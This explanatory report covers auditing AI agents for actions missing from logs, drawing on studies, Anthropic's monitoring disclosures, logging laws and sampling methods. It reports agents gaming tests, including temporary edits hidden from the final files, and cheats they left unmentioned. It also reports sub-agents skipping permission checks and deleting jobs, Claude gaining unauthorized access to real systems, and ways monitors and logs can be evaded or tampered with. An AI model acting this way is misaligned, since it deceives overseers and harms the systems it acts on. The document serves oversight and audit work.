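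A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. In this method, each agent has a secret key that shifts those probabilities slightly. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text and scores how well each key fits the words inside it. The text probably passes from one agent to another where the best-fitting key changes.

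*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, reports that the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent when there were four to six agents. In tests that removed all agent names from transcripts of failed tasks, it identified the right agent only 21.5 to 24.5 percent of the time. Other methods did so at most 4.2 percent of the time.

The method requires every agent to use its key while it writes, because nobody can add the signal afterwards. It also assumes that the agents are honest. An agent's actions may leave no words in the final text. If one agent deleted a folder and another wrote the summary, the text might point only to the second. Nian and colleagues accept that this kind of recovery cannot establish whether an agent followed a policy or repair a record that someone has tampered with.

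### Whether models act differently when they think nobody is recording

Agents might also behave worse in sessions they believe nobody is recording. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that models can often tell when someone is testing them, so it is reasonable to ask whether they also respond to being recorded.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measures how often agents cheat on programming tasks in which one test contradicts the instructions. An agent can pass all the tests only by cheating, for example by writing code that treats the faulty test's input as a special case. With no notice of recording or review, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. It cheated on 6 when told "This session is recorded," 6 when told that a person would review the work, and 8 when told that an AI would.

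A plain rule against special-casing the tests worked best, with one case of cheating in 60 tasks. Because that rule mentions no observer, the notices may have worked partly by reminding the model what people expected of it, rather than by making it expect to be caught. Ghosh says the data cannot separate these explanations.

Ghosh then told the model that the session was recorded but gave it a second command tool, falsely described as unrecorded. If the model had been hiding its cheating from the record, it should have cheated more and used that tool. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the recording notice and 24 when it had neither. It wrote none of the four cheats with the "unrecorded" tool. The experiment was large enough to rule out a return to the original level of cheating but had only a 41 percent chance of detecting an increase half as large.

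In another 40 runs, the model could have edited the transcript of its own session but never did. This is weaker evidence of good behavior than it sounds, because the model may not have known that it could. Apart from one command that listed hidden files, it showed no sign of looking for the transcript.

Some actions left no trace in the finished work, even without any attempt to hide them from the record. In three runs, Claude changed the faulty test to make it pass, ran the tests and then restored the original. The final files looked untouched, and the edits appeared only in a log of tool calls kept where the agent could not reach it.

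Asking the agents for a final report was surprisingly effective. When Ghosh did this, they disclosed all 55 cheats in one set of runs. In the text they wrote during the task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats. But an auditor can rely on such a report only as long as the model admits its cheating.

The effect of a recording notice varies a great deal between models. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran similar tasks with a notice that the system logged every file change and a human auditor would review it. Across the five models in their registered plan, cheating fell somewhat, but the change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They also give a breakdown by model, which includes two that they added later:

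| Model | Cheating without the notice | Cheating with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

This breakdown is exploratory, with 60 runs per cell for each model. The drops for GPT-5.6 and Kimi are too large to attribute easily to chance, but a single notice does not reliably restrain every model.

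Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cheat in any of its 120 runs in Ozer and Nti's study, although it had cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's tasks. The two studies used different tasks and instructions; for example, Ozer and Nti forbade changes to the test file, while Ghosh allowed them. Ozer and Nti also found that one sentence giving the written specification priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 runs that included it. This fits Ghosh's result for the plain rule and suggests that clear instructions matter more than the threat of review.

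These results suggest that logged sessions can be a poor guide to unlogged ones when the agent is told about the logging. Suppose a company logs half of its sessions and tells the agent it is being logged only in those. If the agent behaved as Claude did in Ghosh's first comparison, it would cheat on 10 percent of the impossible tasks in the logged half and 37 percent in the unlogged half. An estimate for the unlogged half based on the logs would be far too low, even if the logs were complete for every session they covered. If the company chose which sessions to log at random and gave the agent the same instructions in all of them, the logged half would be a fair sample.

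## Laboratory disclosures and legal duties to record

AI companies use agents for much of their own work, and nobody reads every transcript. Anthropic has published the rates at which it samples its staff's use of agents, and several incidents its monitoring missed. Laws and draft standards describe records that some operators of AI systems must keep, but contain much less about what happens if a record is missing.

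### How much of its own agent use Anthropic checks

A company *logs* a session if it keeps the transcript, *monitors* it if an AI model checks the transcript for signs of trouble, and *reviews* it if a person reads it. A company that logs every session may review very few of them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14 and covering events up to July 15, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a shortened version of the description, and a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates. Two Claude models check traffic from most internal users after the fact. Opus 4.6 reads only the model's replies, while Opus 4.8 also reads the prompts.

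| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended thinking, from the most common agent harnesses | Opus 4.6 | All |
| Other replies with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding harnesses | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently |

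Opus 4.8 also checks everything that Opus 4.6 flags, and roughly half of the text from agent harnesses reaches it at some point.

These rates cannot be combined into a share of sessions because the categories overlap, one session can contain hundreds of replies, and "most internal users" leaves out an unstated number of people. Anthropic also exempts some non-coding use from monitoring, and says it logs "most" of that traffic.

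Suppose an agent does something harmful over 100 requests in the category sampled at 0.2 percent. If Anthropic samples each request independently, the chance that the monitor receives at least one of them is 18 percent. At a 5 percent sampling rate, the chance would be over 99 percent. The monitor would still have to detect the problem from only the sampled requests.

A second stage filters out likely false alarms and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who review about 50 a week by hand. According to thezvi, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms. Some filter is necessary, because without one, 50 false alarms a week would become about 9,250.

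Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring misses some agent use in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could predict, and that there are simple ways to disable it. It omitted the details from its public report to keep them out of search engines and future training data. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new weaknesses. The weaknesses Anthropic already knew about were more severe.

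On August 31, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use of its frontier models. The post gives no percentage, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this use remains unmonitored.

All of these figures describe Anthropic, and they are no guide to practice at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Missing transcripts and unread ones

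An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many running jobs. Monitoring did not cover this employee's use, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this. The security blog says nobody had logged the employee's use, while thezvi mentions only a lack of monitoring. The security blog's account fits better with Anthropic's uncertainty, because a surviving transcript would probably have shown what the sub-agent was trying to do.

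If the sub-agent had only copied files, Anthropic might never have known. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

In another case, Anthropic had the transcripts but had not noticed what they contained. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

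The logs of these incidents already existed, so more logging would not have exposed them sooner. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

In a letter on August 10, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that Anthropic had not released the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, the office questioned how complete the review was, asking which period, models and types of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000, but nobody can apply that rate to other runs without knowing how Anthropic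 chose the runs it reviewed.

In a third case, from May 2025 to April 2026, a mistaken setting left contractors' conversations with Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also turned off the log of what the filters would have flagged, so the empty log made it look as if no one had made dangerous requests.

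Anthropic still had transcripts and used a Claude model to review them. The model flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic could fill this gap because the transcripts did not depend on the setting that had failed.

### Who checked the figures

Anthropic measured its own coverage. METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could not count sessions themselves. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

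METR also ran a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that agents inside these companies could operate without authorization. An exercise like this could produce coverage figures that can be compared across companies if the evaluators used the same definition of a session at each one and obtained the counts themselves.

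Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on October 19, refers to a recent commitment to embed independent evaluators in the company. It also sets a target of January 1, 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records" of all the company's critical AI development activities. AI would search these records for worrying behavior by people and models.

According to the roadmap, Anthropic now signs all of its internal token traffic, meaning the text its models read and write. Signing has already revealed one harmless fault. Signatures protect integrity, but they do not establish that anyone kept or read the messages.

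### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those that are part of products already under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. According to Zhao, the requirement is currently set to apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for the products.

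Article 12 concerns a system's ability to record logs automatically. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to keep those logs for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system. Both duties apply only to logs under the organization's control.

A six-month retention period may be too short for faults that go unnoticed. Anthropic's contractor setting was wrong for about eleven months. If the company had kept transcripts for only six months, it could have checked only roughly the second half of that period.

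The Act also does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but it generally does not list fields, so a log that omits the recipients of an agent's emails might still comply. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. Similar lists are possible for other systems.

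The three articles also do not require an independent party to write a record. A provider can satisfy the duty by storing a log that its own harness writes, but that log cannot support a claim that every action followed a rule, for the reasons in Zhao's proofs.

The Act probably does not cover most of the internal use described above. A coding agent that helps an AI company with its own research does not appear to do anything listed in Annex III.

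### Draft standards and American state laws

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a draft called AIMS on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident and lists seven minimum fields. Zhao points out that the fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. OWASP, a software security organization, advises operators to log those details.

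AIMS is stricter about approvals. A user's click on a confirmation in an agent's interface does not count as authorization under the draft unless it is tied to a grant from the authorization server. The verdict on tx-23 in Zhao's example depended on that distinction. But AIMS lets each operator write the policy and decide what complies with it. It is also still a work in progress, so even its "MUST" requirements create no legal duty.

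Draft AI 300-1 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. It therefore doesn't cover an agent's approval step or the harness that writes its log, which are parts of the system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Buyers could eventually write such standards into contracts, which may affect practice sooner than legislation does.

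The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) helped to steer, lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing agents. Its summary divides responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. This division is realistic, but each party could assume that another is keeping the log.

California's SB 53 comes closer to regulating internal use of AI models than the AI Act does. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally, and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Many companies wrote such frameworks before they had to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve with published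 policies.

These duties may encourage logging, because a company needs records to investigate an incident. But neither the frameworks nor the incident reports require a company to log a certain share of its agents' sessions. A reporting deadline also does little about incidents the company never detects. Anthropic's three unauthorized intrusions would have stayed unreported until somebody searched the transcripts.

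### What follows when a required record is missing

A duty to record has little force if breaking it has no consequences. ICE's 2024 body-camera directive required officers who did not activate their cameras to explain why in writing, according to the R Street Institute. A February 2025 update largely kept the directive's language.

This rule works only if the officer volunteers that the video is missing or someone notices, and GAO found that ICE cannot be sure it will notice.

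Colorado's 2020 police accountability law goes further. If an officer fails to activate a camera as the law requires, or tampers with the footage, an investigator or court may, but need not, infer that the missing footage would have shown misconduct. This permissive inference does not apply in a criminal case against the officer. The law also makes it harder for prosecutors to introduce unrecorded statements through that officer.

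An exception applies if the camera malfunctioned and the officer either did not know or could not fix it in time, as long as the department's records show that the officer checked it at the start of the shift. This protects honest officers whose cameras break and gives every officer a reason to test the equipment. A similar rule for AI agents could excuse a company for a logging fault if the company had tested its logs regularly.

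Under Colorado's rule, missing video can count against the officer who controlled the camera, whereas in Suffolk County it could work in the officer's favor. The rule changes who is likely to lose when the evidence is insufficient, but a claim that is undecidable in Zhao's terms remains so because the video is still missing.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim for compensation plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the defendant can rebut the presumption.

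The words "at its disposal" leave a gap, because a company that never logged a session has no log to withhold. A second presumption partly fills this gap by requiring a court to presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires. This presumption would cover a high-risk system with no means of logging, but it is less clear that it would help when the manufacturer supplied a working logging function and the customer left it off.

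The directive is also limited to compensating individuals for injury, property damage and loss of data, so a company that wants to know whether an agent read its confidential files would have to rely on a contract or another law.

All three rules depend on someone knowing that an event happened. ICE must notice an unrecorded encounter, a Colorado complainant must describe one, and a European claimant must show damage.

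A legal presumption is also poor evidence for research. It may be fair to decide a case against an officer who left a camera off, but an auditor estimating how often officers break the rules should count that case as unknown rather than as a known violation, and widen the worst-case bounds accordingly.

### Objections to fuller logging

The strongest objection is privacy. According to the R Street Institute, 29 technology and civil liberties organizations opposed extra money for ICE's body cameras because they feared the cameras would be used for mass surveillance. Cameras linked to facial recognition could identify everyone at a protest. The Institute replies that ICE's directive already forbids officers to use cameras solely to record people exercising their First Amendment rights. It sees the problem as a lack of compliance and enforceable rules, and calls for limits on biometric data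 rather than fewer cameras.

Agent logs can be as intrusive as body-camera footage. A full transcript may contain medical details, legal advice or an employee's complaints about a manager. For this reason, Anthropic offers many customers zero data retention. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) states that offering it to everyone would "greatly hamper" the company's efforts to detect misuse.

Anthropic is now moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a cyberattack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. It has caught several attackers who were using a customer's stolen account only by looking across requests over time. Thirty days of data is enough to detect such an attack while it is under way, but is of little use to an investigator who arrives three months later.

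*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a trial, begun in November, of a system that flags potential misuse while customers keep the prompts and replies in their own cloud storage and investigate the alerts themselves. This answers much of the privacy objection, since Anthropic does not hold the conversations. It is less useful to an outside auditor, because the customer whose agents are under investigation also controls the record. The auditor could compare that record with the alerts, but only for requests that the system flagged.

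Companies also want to protect trade secrets and keep attackers from learning about their defenses. Anthropic gives both reasons for the redactions in its public roadmap. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of organizations whose websites Claude misused, to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems.

These reasons justify not publishing a log much better than they justify not keeping one. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that oversees the company. An outside evaluator could read logs under a similar duty of confidentiality. The Product Liability Directive also lets courts protect trade secrets in the evidence they order a company to disclose.

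Cost is a constraint for body cameras. The Trump administration proposed cutting ICE's camera program from $20.5 million and 22 staff to $5.5 million and 3 staff while the agency's enforcement workforce was growing. For AI agents, the main constraint is the time it takes to read the logs. Dai and colleagues' ledger added almost no delay, whereas people at Anthropic can review only about 50 cases a week. A company can therefore keep far more than it reads, and the three intrusions show why that is worthwhile. Nobody noticed them at first, but Anthropic still had the transcripts when it had a reason to look.

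A further objection applies only to AI. thezvi warns that if a company uses what its monitors find to train later models, it may teach them to hide their reasoning instead of behaving better. This is a serious reason to keep the monitors' findings out of training, but it doesn't count against storing transcripts for investigators.

Privacy therefore remains the main difficulty, and how serious it is depends on what the log contains. The text of a conversation can reveal a great deal about a person. An entry that records only when a session started and which account ran it reveals much less, and it is enough to show that a transcript is missing.

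## How to audit for agent actions that were never logged

An auditor needs a list of sessions from another source to notice that a transcript is missing. Finding a missing entry for a single email, payment or deleted file likewise requires a list of those actions from outside the log. Victoria's auditors used this method when they checked for a video of each dispatched job. Auditors can also use it on agents, as long as they make the main decisions before they open the agent's log.

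### Decisions to make before opening the log

The auditor begins with the logging rule. A testable rule specifies a type of action, a period and the details each entry must contain. For example, a firm's rule might be that every email its agent sent outside the firm in October has a log entry with the time, the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. "The harness logs everything the agent does" is too vague to test, because nobody can list everything an agent does. Zhao advises auditors to agree with the operator, before examining any records, on how they will reach a verdict.

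The auditor should count entries that lack a required detail separately from missing entries, following Nian and colleagues' distinction between record fidelity and action coverage.

The auditor must next get a list of events from a source that neither the agent nor its harness writes. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, gives the example of an auditor looking for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents. For the October emails, the auditor would start from the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

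The auditor then removes events the rule doesn't cover, such as emails people sent from the same account, and decides how to match the rest to log entries. A shared identifier is best. Zhao's worksheet recommends that the harness log an identifier for every email and that the gateway record which program sent the email.

Without an identifier, the auditor has to match on recipient, attachment and time, using a time window, as Victoria's auditors did. If emails can wait in the gateway's queue for ten minutes, the window has to be at least that long. The auditor can choose the window by testing it on a different month. The auditor should also let each entry match only one event.

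Auditors need to make these choices before they see any unmatched events, because afterward they can always write an exemption that explains an event away. Dai and colleagues settled their rules before their later runs for the same reason.

### How many events to check

If the list is short, the auditor can check all of it. Otherwise, the auditor draws a random sample from the whole list. But the PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which the risk of missing an error is unacceptable. For an agent, these might be payments, deletions of customer data and changes to access rights.

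If 299 sampled events all have entries, the unlogged share of the list is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If exactly 1 percent of events had no entry, each sampled event would have a 99 percent chance of having one, and the chance that all 299 did would be 0.99 to the 299th power, or just under 5 percent. A larger unlogged share would make that result even less likely.

If all 59 events in a sample have log entries, an auditor can conclude that the unlogged share is below 5 percent. Concluding that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 events, again with no missing entries. An auditor who wants to be able to conclude that the share is below 1 percent even if one entry is missing must plan for 473 events from the start. Even with a share below 1 percent, a list of 200,000 events could include almost 2,000 unlogged ones.

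The calculation fails if the auditor picks ten laptops and takes 30 events from each. Logging often fails for a whole machine at once, as it did during Elastic's rollout. If 1 percent of laptops log nothing, there is a 90 percent chance that ten randomly chosen laptops will include none of them, so all 300 events would probably have log entries.

Suppose instead that 6 of the 299 events have no log entry. The auditor would report an unlogged share of 2.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3 percent. This interval accounts only for sampling error, so the report should also list the exclusions and matching rules.

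Sometimes the auditor cannot tell whether an entry existed, perhaps because a server lost part of the log. The PCAOB's standard suggests treating such items as errors to see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the auditor should look for other evidence. Either way, the auditor should ask why the record is unavailable. Zhao would report the lost log separately from the verdict on what the agent did.

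The auditor should also trace in the other direction, from the agent's log to the gateway. An entry with no matching delivery may describe an email that was never sent, or one that was sent by another route. If it was sent by another route, the event list is incomplete, which the auditor could not have discovered from the list itself.

### What each source covers

An auditor has several possible sources for an event list:

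| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's call records | Requests to the model and its replies | What happened after a reply; calls to other providers; records already deleted |
| Billing counts | How many calls or tokens the provider charged for | What the calls contained |
| Network gateway | Traffic that passes through it | Actions on the local machine; other routes out |
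| Operating-system process records | Programs started, files opened and connections made on one machine | The reason for an action; effects on other machines |
| Logs of the systems acted on | Actions those systems received and logged, whatever route the agent took | Who acted, if people and agents share an account |

The provider's records are useful for finding tool calls that a harness left out of its log, because the model's reply contains the call. But they don't show what happened when the harness ran it. If the call runs a script that deletes a thousand files, the provider has a record of only one call.

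Billing counts are crude but hard for a harness to alter. If the provider charged for 50,000 calls in a month and the agents' logs contain 46,000, at least 4,000 are missing, provided both sides count retries the same way. Equal totals are much weaker evidence that the logs are complete, as Victoria's counts of jobs and videos showed. A bill can also reveal an account that nobody told the auditor about.

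For actions that could do serious harm, the best list of what an agent did usually comes from the system it acted on. A database can log a deletion whether the agent used its normal tool, a script or a stolen password. The auditor still has to check that the database logs deletions and that the agent cannot edit the log.

### Watching from the operating system

A monitor in the operating system can record what an agent does on a machine without help from the harness. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Linux. It uses eBPF, a feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever a chosen event occurs.

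AgentSight collects two streams of data. One is the text the agent exchanges with the model, which AgentSight reads inside the agent's encryption library, where the text is unencrypted. The other is kernel events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a connection to another computer.

To link the two streams, AgentSight keeps a family tree of every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly. It also looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both streams. A second language model then checks the combined trace for suspicious behavior.

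In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to read a system file of user accounts and send it to an outside server, using a command disguised as a step in building a program. The AgentSight monitor captured the whole sequence in 521 events, which it merged into 37. In three other tasks, it slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9 percent.

Zheng and colleagues write that kernel monitoring leaves no system action unobserved, but they did not measure what share of actions AgentSight captured. Work by Pirch and colleagues suggests that it could miss some. They found that a monitor attached to one program can miss other programs which that program starts. It can also miss tools that run in Docker, a system for isolating software, because Docker's background service starts them. The researchers had to add filters for both cases. AgentSight's family tree deals with the first problem,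 but a tool that Docker starts might not appear in the tree.

Monitors can also lose entries on busy machines. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) finds that recording a wide range of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, produces very large logs and loses many entries. AgentSight tries to avoid this by discarding other programs' events inside the kernel. An auditor should still ask whether the monitor counts the events it loses.

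The monitor also needs protection from the agent. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a newer kernel-level tracker, assumes that the kernel and the privileged program that loads the tracker can be trusted. An agent with administrator rights on the machine could break that assumption. Ordinary agent logs are even easier to attack. Pirch and colleagues managed to tamper with the log files of three of the four agents they tested.

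A monitor that watches only the command line misses any files that agents read or edit with built-in tools that don't use it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents go beyond what a user asked, for instance by deleting the only backup of some passwords during a cleanup. To catch actions taken outside the command line, the researchers also collected each agent's own event stream and compared the files before and after each run.

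The file comparison is the only one of those two additions that is independent of the agent. It shows lasting changes, but not reads or edits that the agent later reversed, so it would have missed Claude's temporary changes to the tests in Ghosh's experiment.

### Receipts from both sides

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes an older design that makes it harder to leave out a log entry in networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. Before computer A sends a message to computer B, A logs the message and attaches a signed statement that commits A to the contents of its log up to that entry. B checks the statement, logs the message's arrival and returns a signed statement of its own. Each computer then has proof that the other made an entry.

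Other computers act as witnesses. They collect the signed statements and regularly ask A for the corresponding part of its log. If A sends a log that doesn't match the statements, the witnesses can prove that A tampered with it. If A doesn't answer, they mark it as "suspected" until it does, since a slow network could also explain the delay.

A mail gateway could take B's role and reject any email that arrives without a signed statement from the agent's log. The harness would then have to commit to an entry for each email before sending it through that gateway. The entry might still be false, so the gateway would also have to compare it with the email.

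PeerReview's witnesses also rerun a computer's logged inputs through a trusted copy of its software and compare the results. This works only if the software always produces the same output from the same input, and language models often don't. An auditor might still be able to rerun the harness alone, using the model's recorded replies as inputs.

The design can detect only faults that affect a message to an honest computer. If two computers exchange a message and both leave it out of their logs, the others may never learn of it. This limit matters more for agents than for the networks the design was built for, because an agent can delete a local file without sending any message.

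### Entry numbers, regular signals and planted actions

If log entries are numbered consecutively, a jump from 56 to 58 can show that somebody removed entry 57. But if the harness numbers actions only as it logs them, an action it never logs leaves no gap. It is better for another system to issue the number before the action takes place. For example, if a central server numbers every session at the start and session 312 has no log, the auditor knows that a log is missing.

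A "still recording" signal is a short message that the logger regularly sends to an outside receiver, say once a minute. If the signals stop while other records show that the agent is active, the logger has probably failed or somebody has turned it off. At Elastic, missing signals would have exposed the machines where the script was installed but not yet running, as long as the script itself was responsible for sending the signals and the receiver had a list of machines to expect them from.

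A logger can send the signal and still not record everything. SWE-agent, for example, could have sent one every minute while leaving the tool calls it refused out of the log. If each signal also includes the latest entry number and the log's current fingerprint, nobody can remove entries from the end of the log without contradicting a signal the receiver already has.

An auditor can find faults that drop only some log entries by having the agent perform test actions that should be logged, then checking for the entries, as Datadog did with Copilot Studio. If a fault drops one entry in five at random, 14 test actions have a 96 percent chance of revealing it. The auditor should test refused actions as well as successful ones, and repeat the test after any change of model or harness.

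An auditor can also test the audit itself by planting a few actions that bypass the log and checking whether the matching finds them. Zhao has proposed but not yet run a more thorough trial, which would plant known violations, delete some of the records and then score the auditors' verdicts.

The results are weak evidence of how often real actions go unlogged, because the auditor chose the planted ones. An operator can also pass by logging properly during a test and turning logging off afterwards, though unannounced tests spread over the year make this harder to do.

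### Estimating what both records missed

An auditor can use two incomplete records to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Suppose a gateway lists 1,000 actions in a month, the agent's log lists 940, and 900 appear in both.

The log contains 900 of the gateway's 1,000 actions, or 90 percent. If it also contains 90 percent of all actions, the total is its 940 entries divided by 0.9, or about 1,044. The two records together list 1,040 different actions (1,000 + 940 − 900), so about 4 are missing from both. Biologists use the same calculation, called the Lincoln-Petersen method, to estimate animal populations from the number of tagged animals they recapture.

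Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 1,040 and 1,049. That range depends on the log being just as likely to contain an action the gateway missed as one it recorded.

The estimate will be too low if both records miss the same actions. Suppose the agent also uploaded 200 files from a laptop that had no logger and did not use the gateway. Neither record would include those uploads, so the estimate would still be 1,044, but the true total would be about 1,244.

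A weaker connection between the records can also make the estimate too low. Suppose an agent takes 800 actions on office machines, where each record catches 95 percent, and 200 on home machines, where each catches only 40 percent. Even if the records are independent on each type of machine, combining the figures gives an estimate of about 10 actions missed by both, when the real number is 74. Calculating the two groups separately gives the right answer, but the auditor has to know that the groups differ.

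Matching errors usually push the estimate the other way. If clock differences prevented the auditor from matching 30 of the 900 shared actions in the first example, the estimated number of actions missed by both sources would rise from 4 to about 10. Invented log entries would have a similar effect.

### Counting deaths that neither list contains

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used this method to estimate how many people state and local police had killed. It compared its own Arrest-Related Deaths program with the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports for 2003 through 2009 and 2011. Banks, Couzens and Planty (2015), in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, summarize the results, and a longer technical report gives the number of matches:

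| | Deaths |
|---|---|
| On the Bureau's list | 3,620 |
| On the FBI's list | 3,385 |
| On both | 1,681 |
| On at least one | 5,324 |
| Estimated total | 7,427 |
| Estimated to be on neither | 2,103 (28%) |

The simple formula gives a total of about 7,290. The published estimate is higher because the researchers calculated separately for groups defined by age and by race or Hispanic origin, in case the lists covered some groups better than others.

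Because the lists had no shared names or identifiers to match on, *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens and colleagues, 2015) compared the police agency, the year and the person's sex, age, and race or Hispanic origin. It accepted differences of up to 30 days in the date and five years in age. Where several matches were possible, a computer chose one at random, giving more weight to closer matches, and repeated the process 1,000 times. The estimated coverage of the Bureau's list varied by less than 2 percentage points between repetitions, so the uncertain matches had little effect.

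The assumption that the lists were independent is much weaker. Some state officials who reported deaths to the Bureau used the same reporting systems that supplied the FBI. Ball and Lum (2015), in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, add that many states found cases through the news media. Deaths that attracted attention may have been more likely to appear on both lists, and obscure deaths more likely to appear on neither. Ball and Lum therefore call the estimate of 928 deaths a year a bare minimum.

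The 7,427 figure is also based on the assumption that agencies absent from both lists had killed nobody. If those agencies had as many deaths as the ones that reported, the total would be 9,937. Banks and colleagues think this is probably too high, because agencies on only one list had far fewer deaths than those on both. Even this larger figure does not correct for the overlap Ball and Lum describe.

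An auditor with only a gateway log and an agent log has the same difficulty, because one network failure or one unregistered laptop can keep an action out of both. A third record with different weaknesses would help, such as the log of the database or website that the agent changed. Ball and Lum's organization, which estimates deaths in armed conflicts, generally uses three or more lists.

Finding more cases may help even more than improving the estimate. In the later years, the Bureau began searching the web for deaths. Using the lower estimate of the total, its list covered an estimated 69 percent of police killings by 2011, compared with 49 percent over the whole period.

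### Actions that no method here can find

None of these methods can detect an action that left no trace in any record the auditor can get. An agent might read a confidential file on an unmonitored machine, or run on a private computer with a model that needs no outside provider. It could also change a file and undo the change before anyone compared versions. A two-list estimate covers such actions only if each list had some chance of including them.

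The auditor should therefore limit the conclusion to the event list. They may be justified in saying that fewer than 1 percent of the emails that passed through the gateway were unlogged, but not in applying that figure to all of the agent's actions. The operator can make the list more complete by closing other routes, as Dai and colleagues did with a network whose only exit was their relay, but this has no effect on a machine outside that network.

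### Who should hold the independent record

The agent and the people who run it should have no control over the independent record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity center of the US standards institute NIST has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. A separate security team can keep such logs, but this may not be enough when the company itself is under suspicion, since senior managers may control both that team and the one running the agent.

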